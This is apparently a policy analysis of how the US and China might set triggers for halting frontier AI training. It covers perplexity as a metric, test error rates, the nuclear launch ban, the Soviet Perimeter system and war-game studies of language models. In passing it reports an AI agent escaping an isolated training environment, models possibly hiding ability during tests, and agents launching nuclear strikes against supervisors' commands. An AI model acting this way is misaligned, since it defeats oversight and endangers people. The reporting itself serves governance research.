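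Anthropic is trying out a 14-day version and has delayed a pretraining run by six weeks. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, estimates the effects of these measures. The full 60 to 90 days, applied to every improvement from January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months. The 14-day version would delay it by about two weeks if it stayed in place throughout. The six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The figures come from a model with wide uncertainty, but they suggest to anyone deciding on T that halting a single pretraining run while research continues achieves very little.

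Lifland also disagrees with Amodei about thresholds. Amodei wants governments to be able to block training that poses an unacceptable risk, under a well-defined procedure that avoids arbitrary judgements. Lifland supports giving governments this power but doubts that any procedure can avoid contested judgement calls, given how immature risk assessment is. He is more hopeful about limiting the computing power that companies use for AI research.

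Shlomit Wagman, a Harvard fellow and former head of Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, has proposed something closer to a true halt trigger. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (2026), she argues that the two governments should negotiate when to brake rather than how fast AI should develop in general. They would agree on warning signs, and specified development steps would slow or pause when those signs showed a dangerous capability approaching faster than safeguards could keep up. Her candidate signs include rapid growth in the share of AI research that AI does by itself, more sophisticated attempts to manipulate tests, sharp progress towards dangerous biological or cyber capabilities, unusual increases in computing power, and practices that make it harder for humans to see what AI systems are doing.

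Wagman wants the brakes to work before a model has the dangerous capability, because afterwards it may be too late. This is sensible, but it makes θ harder to choose, since the parties have to predict how far ahead of the danger a warning sign will appear. She gives no number for any of her signs, though some can be measured. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Even so, one government could take "rapid" growth in AI's share of research to mean five percentage points a year, while another could take it to mean thirty.

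On 30 November 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published *People must remain in control of the future*, an OpenAI essay that proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. They wrote that the limits should evolve and that a company should have to show that it has sufficient safeguards before passing one. They also disclosed that OpenAI had suspended work on its strongest models in September because an AI agent had escaped from an isolated training environment.

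Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check that labs respect it, or what would happen to a lab that did not. They say only that the limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do. In a commentary on the essay, *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) calls the principles a "fancy" way "of saying there are no limits". That is a little unfair, because this proposal, unlike most earlier ones, includes a candidate for M.

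### Perplexity as a yardstick

The candidate is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Suppose a test text has n tokens, and let pᵢ be the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came i-th. The average loss is

L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) ÷ n

and perplexity is e raised to the power L. A perfect predictor would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1. Because better models have lower losses, a halt trigger based on loss would fire when the number fell to θ.

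*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), the essay that launched the idea on 22 November, argues that most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict a huge body of text, and that other methods mainly harness it. If so, loss tracks the source of AI progress. OpenAI measures loss on internal code that it keeps out of the training data, so that a model cannot score well by reciting what it memorised. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and models began to solve open mathematical problems once it reached about 0.76, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). If the loss uses natural logarithms, the typical probability that models gave to the correct next token rose from about 37% to 47%. That change looks small for such a difference in ability, so the parties would have to set θ to within a few hundredths.

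Loss has practical advantages as a halt trigger. A developer can compute it repeatedly during pretraining and stop the run at the agreed value, before the model becomes a product. Loss also reflects algorithmic improvements that a compute threshold would miss. For this reason, a METR employee quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) thought perplexity was much better than compute alone, though they were unsure it was exactly the right metric.

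Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but he saw three drawbacks in using it to set a limit.

A trigger based on loss would miss whatever a model learns in reinforcement learning. Kaplan compared loss with Anthropic's internal index of capabilities, and oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists the results. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on the index. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3, 0.876 against 0.902, yet o3 scores 149 and GPT-4.5 only 137. A rule that halted training when loss fell below 0.88 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but not o3, the stronger model.

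Kaplan also argues that labs could game the measure by changing how they arrange training and format the test text. Finally, he argues that if an agreement caps pretraining loss, labs will put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks may be more dangerous.

Loss is also hard to compare between companies. Each lab tests its models on its own code, so Anthropic's 0.9 and OpenAI's 0.9 mean different things, and only the slopes of the curves are comparable. O'Shei (2026), in *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate*, adds that loss depends on how a model divides text into tokens, which labs could correct for by calculating loss per character. Labs could also agree on a common test text, but they would have to keep it secret from everyone who trains models, including themselves. O'Shei objects more fundamentally that a model's skill at predicting text does not show what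 it will do with access to real systems.

Pachocki came closest to replying in an interview with *MIT Technology Review* published on 7 December. He said that ordinary benchmarks are open to interpretation and that companies can game them, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Warns of AI Arms Race, Proposes Shared Progress Metric* (2026). This is a fair point against relying on benchmarks alone, but it does not address o3 and GPT-4.5.

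Pachocki's original proposal offers a better defence, since by Kaplan's own account it would base the limits on loss "and other measurements". Kaplan also wants several measures: overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Their positions are therefore closer than the exchange suggests. But an agreement with several indicators also needs a rule for combining them. If any one indicator can start the halt, false alarms become more common, and if all of them must reach their thresholds, a lab can avoid the halt by keeping just one below its threshold.

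The parties could address part of Kaplan's point about incentives by widening T so that reinforcement learning stops along with pretraining when loss reaches θ. A lab could still hold its loss just above θ and keep improving its models by reinforcement learning indefinitely. To prevent this, the parties would need a second indicator that covers the finished model.

### The missing parts

| Proposal | Indicator | Threshold | Measurement | Judge | Scope | Resumption |
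|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft halt agreement | None, since the halt starts at once | None | Not needed to start; chip monitoring checks compliance | US–China-led council | Runs above 10²⁴ operations and some research | When superintelligence can be safe |
| OpenAI's framework | Dangerous capabilities | "Critical" tier | OpenAI's tests | OpenAI | OpenAI's development | Better controls |
| Shanghai framework | Dangerous capabilities | Red zone | Developer's tests | Developer | Development or deployment of the model | Model leaves the red zone |
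| Waiting period, November 2026 | Capability of a new model | "Significantly greater", no number | Open | Agency can extend the period | Using the model to improve successors | After 60 to 90 days |
| Pact of warning signs | Several signs | No numbers | Varies by sign | Embedded evaluators, in part | "Specified development steps" | Implied: safeguards catch up |
| Altman–Brockman limits | Perplexity suggested | Not set | Each lab's own code at present | Not named | Progress past the limit | Sufficient safeguards shown |

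The company frameworks are the most complete, but each binds only the company that adopts it. The proposals that would bind rivals leave the threshold unspecified or, like the draft halt agreement, don't use one. This is partly because the proposals are recent, and partly because every company close to a proposed number has reason to object to it.

### When the test is wrong

Even a complete rule depends on an imperfect measurement. Epoch AI gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154.0 on its capabilities index, with an uncertainty range of 151.5 to 158.4. If a treaty set the threshold at 155, two honest experts could disagree about whether the model had crossed it.

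A simpler example shows how often a test might get the answer wrong. Let the dangerous level be 50 and a model's true ability 52. The test is unbiased, but its scores vary around the true value in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 4 points. The model is 2 points over the threshold, or half a standard deviation, so the chance that it scores below 50 is

P(score < 50) = Φ((50 − 52) ÷ 4) = Φ(−0.5) ≈ 31%

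where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Nearly a third of the time, the test misses the crossing and training continues.

The parties could halt training at a lower score to be safe, but this would also stop more models that have not reached the dangerous level. The table shows the effect on the model at 52 and on a second model whose true ability is 48.

| Score that starts the halt | Missed crossing, true ability 52 | False alarm, true ability 48 |
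|---|---|---|
| 54 | 69% | 7% |
| 52 | 50% | 16% |
| 50 | 31% | 31% |
| 48 | 16% | 50% |
| 46 | 7% | 69% |
| 44 | 2% | 84% |

A better test reduces both errors, whereas changing the cut-off score on a given test reduces one only by increasing the other. If the parties average four independent tests, the standard deviation falls from 4 points to 2, and at a cut-off of 50 both error rates drop to about 16%. Testing again later also reduces the chance of missing a model that has passed the threshold. Even with a single test each time, if the model improves from 52 to 54 between tests, the chance that both miss it is only about 5%, though by the second test it is further past the threshold.

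Because the rule applies to "any covered model", false alarms become more likely as more models are tested. Suppose five companies each have a model with a true ability of 48, and each model takes the test once. With a cut-off of 50, the chance that at least one of them triggers a halt for everybody is about 84%. The parties could require a second test before halting, but that would also make them more likely to miss a model whose true ability is above the cut-off.

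Averaging does not remove an error that affects every test in the same way. If testers consistently fail to bring out a model's full ability, or the model hides some of it, scores could run 3 points too low. The model at 52 would then average 49, and a single test would put it below the threshold about 60% of the time. Repeating the test a hundred times would make the parties more confident in the wrong answer.

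Where to put the cut-off depends on how bad each mistake would be. Say that abilities of 48 and 52 are equally likely before the test, and that a missed crossing costs k times as much as a false alarm. The parties then minimise their expected cost if they halt at any score above

c = 50 − (σ² × ln k) ÷ 4

where σ is the standard deviation of the test and the 4 is the gap between the two possible abilities. If a missed crossing is ten times worse and σ is 4, the best cut-off is about 40.8, and a model at 48 would set off the halt 96% of the time. With a much more precise test, where σ is 1, the cut-off rises to 49.4 and false alarms fall to about 8%. Someone who fears a missed crossing far more than a needless halt, and who does not trust the available tests, therefore has little to gain from waiting for a trigger. The unconditional halt that Scher and colleagues propose would stop training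 in almost the same cases, without the argument over the score.

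## Why the launch ban supplies no such trigger

Four premises together imply that the launch ban, the one commitment on AI that Washington and Beijing already share, will not help negotiators who cannot agree on an indicator or a threshold.

1. The launch ban forbids a government to give an AI system a certain role. It sets no limit on the system's properties, such as its size, its test scores or the way its developer trained it.
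2. A halt trigger has to fire on a property of models or training runs.
3. No such property tracks delegation, meaning whether a government has given a system launch authority.
4. A government cures a breach of the ban by taking the system out of the chain of command, so even a proven breach gives no reason to stop training.

If all four hold, the ban supplies no indicator, threshold or remedy that involves training. The two governments could still agree on a halt trigger, but they would have to write all of it from scratch.

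### Roles and properties

A system has a role only because an organisation gave it one. Computer Weekly reported that in February 2026 Anthropic set a "red line" that kept the US Department of Defense from using its Claude models for mass surveillance or in fully autonomous weapons. The launch ban likewise restricts use, but governments impose it on themselves.

Perry World House argues more broadly that the consequences of military AI "run through organizations rather than through the capabilities of any individual model". Armed forces benefit from a new technology when they build it into their training, doctrine and routines, so two armies with the same model could end up with very different command systems. The paper also argues that militaries absorb AI slowly, and that this pace matters more for reducing nuclear risk than the pace of AI progress. If that is right, the date a company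 finishes a training run is a poor guide to when any country's nuclear command will change. This is a judgement about how armed forces usually behave, and a frightened government could move faster.

Someone could object that the ban contains an unstated condition that AI must remain controllable. Humans can control the decision to use nuclear weapons only if AI systems stay where humans put them. A government whose companies were training models that could break into any network could hardly promise that humans would keep control of its missiles. On this reading, training that threatened human control of AI would also threaten the promise.

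But a promise can depend on a condition without regulating it. A bank that promises to keep deposits safe in its vault relies on burglars not having better drills. If they get better drills, the bank has to strengthen the vault, but it has made no promise about the manufacture of drills. A government in the same position could cut its launch network off from outside systems, or keep AI models away from it altogether. The condition is also too vague to supply a threshold, since nobody has specified which humans must be able to control which systems, or how reliably. The Lima sentence also does not mention AI. The first premise therefore still holds. The worry about controllability is a good reason for governments to negotiate limits on AI, but they have not yet done so.

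The claim that a halt trigger must be based on models or training runs is easier to dispute. The two governments could agree to stop frontier training if either of them gave an AI system launch authority. The indicator would be the number of such systems, and the threshold would be one. Some of Wagman's warning signs also concern how a company does its research rather than properties of its models.

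Parties could agree to halt training after any event they can observe, but the halt will come at a useful moment only if the event becomes more likely as training makes models more dangerous. A breach of the launch ban is a poor trigger by that standard. A government could commit one with a few lines of old software, which would halt frontier training for no good reason, and models could become extremely dangerous without any government committing one. A country that discovered that its rival had put a machine in charge of its missiles would also probably want better AI for its own warning and defence systems, just when the rule required it to stop training. Nothing in the existing statements links a breach to a halt, so that link would require a new agreement.

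### Capability and delegation

The argument depends mostly on the premise about delegation, because if some measurable property of models varied with delegation, negotiators could use it as an indicator even though it isn't in the ban. The table sorts systems by capability and by whether they can order a launch.

| | No launch authority | Launch authority |
|---|---|---|
| **Simple software** | A program that reports radar contacts to an officer | An automatic version of the Soviet Perimeter system |
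| **Frontier AI** | Today's leading models, as far as anyone knows | No known case |

The launch ban applies according to whether a system has launch authority, while a halt trigger based on capability depends on how advanced the system is. The ban could serve as the trigger if simple systems never had launch authority and advanced ones usually did. But the Soviet Union came close to giving a simple system launch authority 40 years ago, and frontier AI now has thousands of uses that involve no launch authority.

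### Perimeter

In the early 1980s, Soviet planners feared a strike that would kill the country's leaders before they could order retaliation. American submarines could fire from close range, and new American missiles in West Germany needed only minutes to reach Soviet territory. The Soviet Union responded by building Perimeter, often called the Dead Hand in the West, which entered service in January 1985. It relied on command rockets that carried radio transmitters instead of warheads. In flight, these rockets would broadcast launch orders to surviving missiles, even if every normal communication link had failed.

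Bruce Blair, an American expert on nuclear command, revealed the first details of the Dead Hand system in 1993, according to the blog post *the dead hand* (2009). Valery Yarynich, who had helped develop the system, later described its logic to *Wired*. *Dead Hand System*, a page on the radio hobbyist site HFUnderground, reproduces his account.

According to Yarynich, Perimeter stayed half dormant until a high official switched it on in a crisis. It then monitored seismic, radiation and air-pressure sensors for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. If it detected them, it checked whether it was still connected to the General Staff. If the connection worked and 15 minutes to an hour passed without further signs of attack, the system shut itself down, on the assumption that people who could order retaliation were still alive. If the connection was dead, it passed launch authority to whoever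 was on duty in a protected bunker, bypassing the usual chain of command.

The main condition is short enough to write out:

authority passes if A and E and not G

Here A means that an official has activated the system, E that the sensors indicate nuclear explosions, and G that the General Staff can still be reached. Three yes-or-no answers can combine in eight ways, and only one leads to a launch decision in the bunker. A handful of electrical relays could check for that combination. The difficult engineering went into the sensors, the rockets and the radio links, which had to work during a nuclear war.

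People still disagree about what happened next, particularly whether a human had to act. The research institute RAND calls Perimeter an automated system that allows a launch without oversight or real-time commands from the national leadership, and analyses a false indication from it as one of three routes to an accidental nuclear war. In *Putin Reveals Existence Of New Nuclear Command Bunker*, the defence news site TWZ says more recent reporting indicates that people operated Perimeter's central components from inside a mountain, Kosvinsky Kamen, whereas writers had long described the system as a doomsday machine like the one in the film *Dr. Strangelove*. Leaders could authorise these operators in advance to launch if certain conditions were met.

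Soviet insiders also disagree about whether the system was automatic. *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995) collects interviews with former officials, conducted for the Pentagon after the Cold War. Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the missile forces, described a system that would launch automatically once someone had activated it in a crisis. Viktor Surikov, a missile designer, said that he had worked on an automatic design but that the military leadership rejected it. In *The Dead Hand*, the journalist David Hoffman similarly concluded that duty officers keep the final decision. He drew largely on the papers of Vitaly Katayev, a Central Committee staff member who kept detailed technical notebooks, according to the Wilson Center's *Book Discussion*. On balance, this evidence favours a system that includes people, though some writers still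 leave open the possibility of an automatic mode.

Yarynich and another Soviet insider, Alexander Zheleznyakov, argued that Perimeter was meant to restrain Soviet leaders. The blog post *Perimeter, again* quotes Zheleznyakov as saying the point was "to cool down all these hotheads". A leader who saw an ambiguous warning could wait, because Perimeter would retaliate even if the warning proved true and the leader died. Partial automation may therefore have reduced the danger of a hasty launch while creating another, since the sensors could be wrong.

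Either version supports the premise. If Perimeter was automatic, a machine held launch authority in 1985 without any machine learning. If officers in the bunker made the final decision, removing them would have required a change in wiring and procedure, and Surikov's account suggests that engineers already knew how to do this. The launch ban distinguishes the two arrangements because in Yarynich's version a human still decides, even if only a duty officer, but no measurement of the computers would have revealed that difference.

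Perimeter probably still exists. Viktor Yesin, a former chief of staff of the Russian missile forces, said in 2018 that it was working and that Russia had improved it. Russia was not a party to the Lima statement.

### Frontier models without launch authority

No public evidence suggests that any frontier model can order a nuclear launch. According to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that humans will remain in control of the decision. Companies that sell AI to armed forces have taken the same position. "We do not think AI should make nuclear decisions," the contractor Scale AI wrote on 3 December 2026 in *Introducing NDM Bench*.

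The public record suggests that AI capability is a poor indicator of whether launch authority has been delegated to AI, though secrecy makes it impossible to be sure. Between 2022 and 2026, language models went from writing passable essays to proving famous mathematical conjectures, but there were still no known cases of delegation.

Comparing countries does not help either. The score of the world's best AI model does not depend on whether a particular government has automated its missile launches, so the model would reach a threshold on that score on the same day for every government, cautious or reckless.

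### The temptation to delegate

Better models could still make delegation more likely over time. No sensible leader would give control of nuclear weapons to a model that makes basic counting errors, but the same leader might reconsider if a system had outperformed the general staff in every exercise for five years. According to Stanford's AI institute, HAI, proponents of using language models in military and diplomatic decisions argue that the models could process more information, decide much faster and allocate resources more efficiently. These arguments grow stronger as models improve, and speed matters most when a leader has less than ten minutes to decide.

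This objection has some force, but it shows only that capability might be a risk factor. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of either government delegating launch authority in a given year is 1% with current models and 3% with models that have reached some threshold. Capability would then triple the risk, which is serious. But if a halt were triggered at that threshold, there would still be a 97% chance that neither government delegated that year. The halt also wouldn't undo the increase in risk, because the models that had reached the threshold would still exist and the governments could still delegate to them. Someone who fears delegation enough might accept that many false alarms, but the ban doesn't specify how to weigh false alarms against the risk of delegation.

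Better AI is also only one reason a government might be tempted to automate nuclear launch. The Soviet Union considered automatic retaliation because it feared losing its leaders, and the quality of its software mattered little. Kenneth Payne, in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), cites experimental work by Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz which suggests that nuclear threats backed by automated systems may be more credible because humans have less control over them. A government that wanted this advantage would need a machine that its enemies believed nobody could switch off, but the machine would not have to be intelligent. Simple software might be more convincing than a model whose decision could change.

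### Language models in nuclear war games

One could also link capability to the launch ban by arguing that more advanced models behave differently in a nuclear crisis. If they were more inclined to launch, a measure of capability would at least indicate how dangerous a breach of the ban would be. Researchers have tested this in simulations since the early days of ChatGPT.

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) reports one of the first such experiments. Eight imaginary countries, all controlled by copies of the same model, interacted for 14 simulated days. On each turn, they chose from 27 actions ranging from trade talks to a full nuclear attack. The researchers tested five models in three starting situations, with ten runs of each. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 used nuclear weapons in roughly 0.2% of their actions, while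 GPT-4 and Claude 2 never did.

The fifth model was GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without the later training to follow instructions and avoid harm. About 7% of its actions were nuclear, and it once justified an attack by saying "We have it! Let's use it." GPT-4 and GPT-4-Base came out of essentially the same pretraining, so a threshold on pretraining compute would not distinguish them, even though GPT-4-Base launched nuclear weapons regularly and GPT-4 never did. Between the finished OpenAI models, the more capable GPT-4 was also the more peaceful. All these models are now obsolete, and the base model received less information about earlier turns than the others, so the rates are weak evidence about current AI.

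Payne's own experiment used newer models and much longer games. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. Each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, smaller weapons meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games.

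Claude Sonnet 4 crossed that line in 86% of its games, Gemini 3 Flash in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. All-out nuclear war was much rarer. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice because the simulation randomly turned some choices into more extreme ones. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing.

Claude Sonnet 4 was the oldest of the three models and used tactical weapons the most, so these results do not suggest that escalation rises with capability. Three models from three companies could not establish a trend anyway. Deadlines had a clearer effect. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games and in all of its games with a deadline. Payne concedes that the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, which makes the two effects hard to separate completely.

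League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, expected similar results but at first did not get them. Their models controlled two nuclear powers in a border dispute, set their own goals and described their moves freely instead of picking from a menu. The models avoided war, and did so again after one country received new tactical nuclear weapons. The game turned nuclear only when League and Dawson gave that country the objective of settling the dispute on its own terms. They suspect that this objective caused the escalation, while other analysts blame training data full of writing on coercion and deterrence. League and Dawson acknowledge that they ran each version too few times to tell which explanation is right.

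In the largest of these studies, models answered single questions instead of playing out a crisis. Jensen and colleagues, at Scale AI and the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, gave eight models 151 scenarios written by international relations experts. They varied the country and the wording, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the share of answers that chose either a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8% (Baidu's ERNIE 4.5) to 23% (GLM-4.7). Every model chose nuclear use in less than 2% of its answers.

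That figure looks very different from Payne's 95%, and part of the gap is a matter of counting. One of Payne's games lasted almost 16 turns on average, with two players choosing on each turn, so it contained about 31 choices. If each choice had an independent 2% chance of being nuclear use, the probability of at least one in a game would be

1 − 0.98³¹ ≈ 47%

Reaching 95% would require a chance of about 9% for each choice. The remaining difference presumably comes from the game's design, in which a crisis builds over many turns and one side has to lose.

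Capability does not explain the pattern in this study either. Gemini 3.1 Pro, probably the strongest model in the group, was the most likely to choose no escalation (58% of answers) and also the most likely to choose nuclear use (1.9%). The average rate of nuclear threats and nuclear use was 31% when the models advised North Korea and about 10% when they advised the United States. Jensen and colleagues point out that this difference need not be a bias, because countries have different nuclear doctrines. The models gave the same answer in all five runs of a question only 43% of the time.

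*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) provides a cleaner comparison because three of its nine models came from the same company. Each model advised a nuclear power called Alpha on the last move of a game against Beta, which had no nuclear weapons and could not retaliate. The instructions told the model to win and did not mention civilians or morality. The table gives the share of 30 runs with English instructions in which each Claude model launched.

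| Model, from smallest to largest | Alpha is losing | The sides are level | Alpha is winning easily |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 33% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97% | 93% | 40% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90% | 0% | 0% |

Sonnet, the middle model, was the most dangerous in every situation. Opus, the largest, launched when that was the only way to win and never otherwise. Aggression rose from Haiku to Sonnet and fell from Sonnet to Opus, so testing either pair alone would have given a misleading picture of how capability affects it.

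Sonnet's launch rate also varied with the language it reasoned in. When Alpha was winning easily and Touchent told Sonnet to write out its reasoning in English, it launched in 93% of runs. The rate fell to 37% when the same English prompt told it to reason in Japanese. Five of the other models launched in nearly every condition regardless of language. One of them, GPT-5.2, launched in every English run, although it had been the most restrained player in Payne's games and almost never chose nuclear use in Jensen and colleagues' tests. The same model can therefore appear restrained or aggressive depending on how the test is designed.

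An informal test from last month suggests that behavior doesn't consistently follow size in newer models either. In *I gave five AIs the nuclear button* (2026), Samuel Fitoussi asked models whether to destroy an enemy missile battery when doing so would save 1,000 of their own civilians and kill 1,000 of the enemy's. Despite the title, he did not describe this strike as nuclear. Claude Sonnet 5.5 attacked in 27 of 32 runs when the enemy civilians were Chinese and in none when they were American. The larger Opus 5.5 did not share this pattern, and the smaller Haiku 5.5 showed it only weakly. This is one writer's experiment, with small samples.

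*Nuclear Deployed!* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that capability does matter. In 14,400 simulations with 12 models acting as autonomous agents, stronger reasoning often increased the risk of catastrophic behaviour. Some agents disobeyed instructions, including by launching nuclear strikes in defiance of a supervisor's commands, according to a summary in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026). Developers deliberately train reasoning ability, so the finding is a serious warning. However, it covers models from 2024 and early 2025, and Touchent's results with later models do not fit a steady increase in risk.

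Even a steady increase would not affect the premise about delegation. In every one of these experiments, researchers ask a model to choose or recommend the move, so they have already delegated the decision and are measuring what the model does with that power. A launch rate of 90% in a game is an excellent reason not to give that model authority over real missiles, but it is not evidence about whether anyone has done so.

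Although the launch rate is a property of models, it would be a poor indicator to base a treaty on because it falls by more than half when the model reasons in Japanese. Fujimoto and Benz also argue that AI has nothing comparable to the physical measurements inspectors use to verify nuclear agreements. The difference between GPT-4 and its base version suggests that a developer would respond to a bad score by training the model more.

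The third premise therefore holds with a qualification. No known property of models shows whether a government has delegated launch authority, but greater capability may make delegation more tempting, and some kinds of training may make it more dangerous.

### How a government cures a breach

If the United States discovered that one of its command systems could order a launch without a human decision, it would comply with the ban again by disconnecting the system or inserting a person with real power to refuse. The model could still be used for other work, such as summarising reports. Stopping frontier training would not restore compliance, because the system would still be running on a model that had already been trained.

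Military engineers have dealt with dangerous components in this way before. In June 1980, American warning displays showed nonexistent Soviet missiles, which investigators traced to a faulty computer chip. The military replaced the chip and changed how it checked its messages, and chip factories kept operating. AI models would be harder to repair. As the blog post *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) notes, people do not normally know how an AI system reaches its conclusions. Engineers who found a fault in one copy of a model might be unable to explain it, and every other copy would probably have it too. This would justify removing the model from every similar military job, which is still a restriction on use.

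A model might influence a launch even if no one has given it a role in one. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, argue that current AI could do this by influencing the people who decide. It could amplify their psychological blind spots, speed up escalation and overload them with information during a crisis. Automation bias would make these effects worse. The influence could also begin years earlier, in the exercises where generals learn what to expect. Matlin (2026), in *AI Is Not Ready for Strategic Conflicts*, warns that when a language model runs a war game, its wording determines both what the players attempt and what counts as having happened. He lists "decision laundering" among the dangers, a term that fits a choice that starts with a model and reaches the president as staff advice.

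Removing the system from command would not fix this, because it was never in command. A hundred analysts might have the model on their laptops, and officials might not know which paragraphs of a briefing it had written. But this kind of influence does not breach the launch ban as long as a human makes the decision, so a training halt would have no breach to remedy. The measures that would help are also rules about use. Matlin, for example, says war games that rely on language models should not inform planning or doctrine without a safety case that outsiders can audit. Slovic and Lin's argument counts against a halt as the remedy, since they locate the danger in AI that already exists. A government could reasonably worry that a tired official might find a more persuasive model harder to resist, but it would have to justify limiting training on grounds other than the ban.

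The case is harder when a model acquires the ability to launch nuclear weapons on its own, for instance by breaking into a command network. Disconnecting one copy would not reveal what the other copies could do, and the incident would be evidence about the model and how its developer trained it. The fourth premise therefore also has to be limited to systems that a government has given launch authority, because it does not settle what should happen when a system takes that authority for itself.

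## What each side could check

A government can disconnect an AI system that has launch authority only if it knows the system has that authority. Its own officers can check by reading the procedures and testing the software. A rival government that wanted the same assurance would have to inspect the other country's most closely guarded system. To check a training halt, it would look for very large data centers.

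### Inspecting a chain of command

To confirm that no machine could order an American nuclear launch, Chinese inspectors would have to read the software between the warning sensors and the launch crews, including the settings that determine what happens when nobody answers. They would also need the written procedures, because a machine's recommendation has the same effect as an order if the rules require an officer to pass it on. They would want to watch rehearsals too, since an officer who has approved the machine's choice in every drill may well do the same in a war.

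Inspecting the launch software on one day would prove little about how it worked the next. A program that waits for an officer's approval might differ by one line of code from one that launches unless the officer objects within five minutes. Both would run on the same computers in the same bunker with the same staff. A technician could switch from one to the other quickly, and satellites could not detect the change.

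Outsiders can remain ignorant of a nuclear launch system for a long time, as they did with Perimeter, and even its former insiders disagree about whether it could fire by itself. Inspectors would have found this easier to determine than historians have, but only if Moscow had let them in.

Moscow would have had good reason to refuse. To inspect military AI, countries would first have to agree on sharing model weights, code, training data and logs, according to Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem*. For a nuclear warning system, that material could show a rival which sensor readings the system treats as an attack, and therefore how to hide a real attack or fake one. Three weeks after the Lima meeting, Saltini and Pan (2024) wrote in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* that there was "no simple way to verify" promises of human control.

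### Declarations, talks and demonstrations

The easiest step short of inspection is for governments to make a more exact declaration than the Lima statement or China's 2025 white paper, which SIPRI (2026), the Stockholm peace research institute, describes as even broader. Each government could declare that none of its systems will send a launch order if the officers on duty do nothing. A government later caught with such a system could not claim to have read the Lima statement differently, but the declaration would not show whether the system existed.

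Talks on doctrine would reveal a little more. Officers could explain who takes over if the leaders die, whether any orders exist in advance, and how long a person has to refuse. They might have to define their terms first. SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025) reports that states and experts broadly agree on keeping human control but disagree about what it means. The other country could compare the answers with what its spies learn from exercises and intercepted messages, so talks might expose a careless lie. They might also clear up a misunderstanding. Some questions would probably go unanswered, since a government may want its enemies to be unsure what would happen after a strike on its capital.

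A host country could also stage a mock launch and let visitors see the sequence stop when an officer refuses. This would prove that the host has a working system with a human in the loop, but not that the real command post uses it. To reduce that doubt, the host could give visitors a cryptographic fingerprint of the software, a short code that changes if anyone alters the program, and let them compare it on later visits. But the visitors would have to trust the host's machine to report the right fingerprint, and the fingerprint would not show how officers act under pressure.

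Saltini and Pan would supplement the promise of human control with a numerical safety goal, such as a risk of accidental launch below 1 in 10 million a year. Engineers would estimate the risk with an event tree, a method from the regulation of nuclear power stations that multiplies the chances of each safeguard failing. Imagine that an AI system reports a nonexistent attack once a year, other sensors fail to correct it one time in 1,000, officers then miss the error one time in 100, and the leader orders a strike one time in ten. The annual risk is

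1 × 0.001 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.000001

or 1 in a million, ten times the limit. The method could expose a dangerous system that has a human in the loop, which the launch ban ignores. It would be even harder for a rival to check, though. Eighty years without an accidental launch show, with 95% confidence, only that the average risk was below about 4% a year. Anything more precise depends on estimates of how secret equipment fails. Saltini and Pan accept that governments may find the risk impossible to quantify with confidence, but think the attempt would at least show how little a bare promise of human control guarantees.

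### Finding a training run

Frontier training is much easier to see. By early 2025 it was approaching hundreds of thousands of chips and still growing, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025). Nvidia's H100, a common chip at the time, draws 700 watts, or roughly 1.4 kilowatts with its share of the servers, networking and cooling. A run on 200,000 of them would need about 280 megawatts, usually for months, which is about as much power as 230,000 American homes use. A site like that needs substations and cooling equipment that satellites can photograph.

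Baker and colleagues would start by having companies declare their large computing clusters and what they use them for. Inspectors would then have to confirm four things:

1. The company really did the training it declared.
2. That training obeyed the agreed rule.
3. Nothing else of importance ran on the same chips.
4. The country has no other large clusters.

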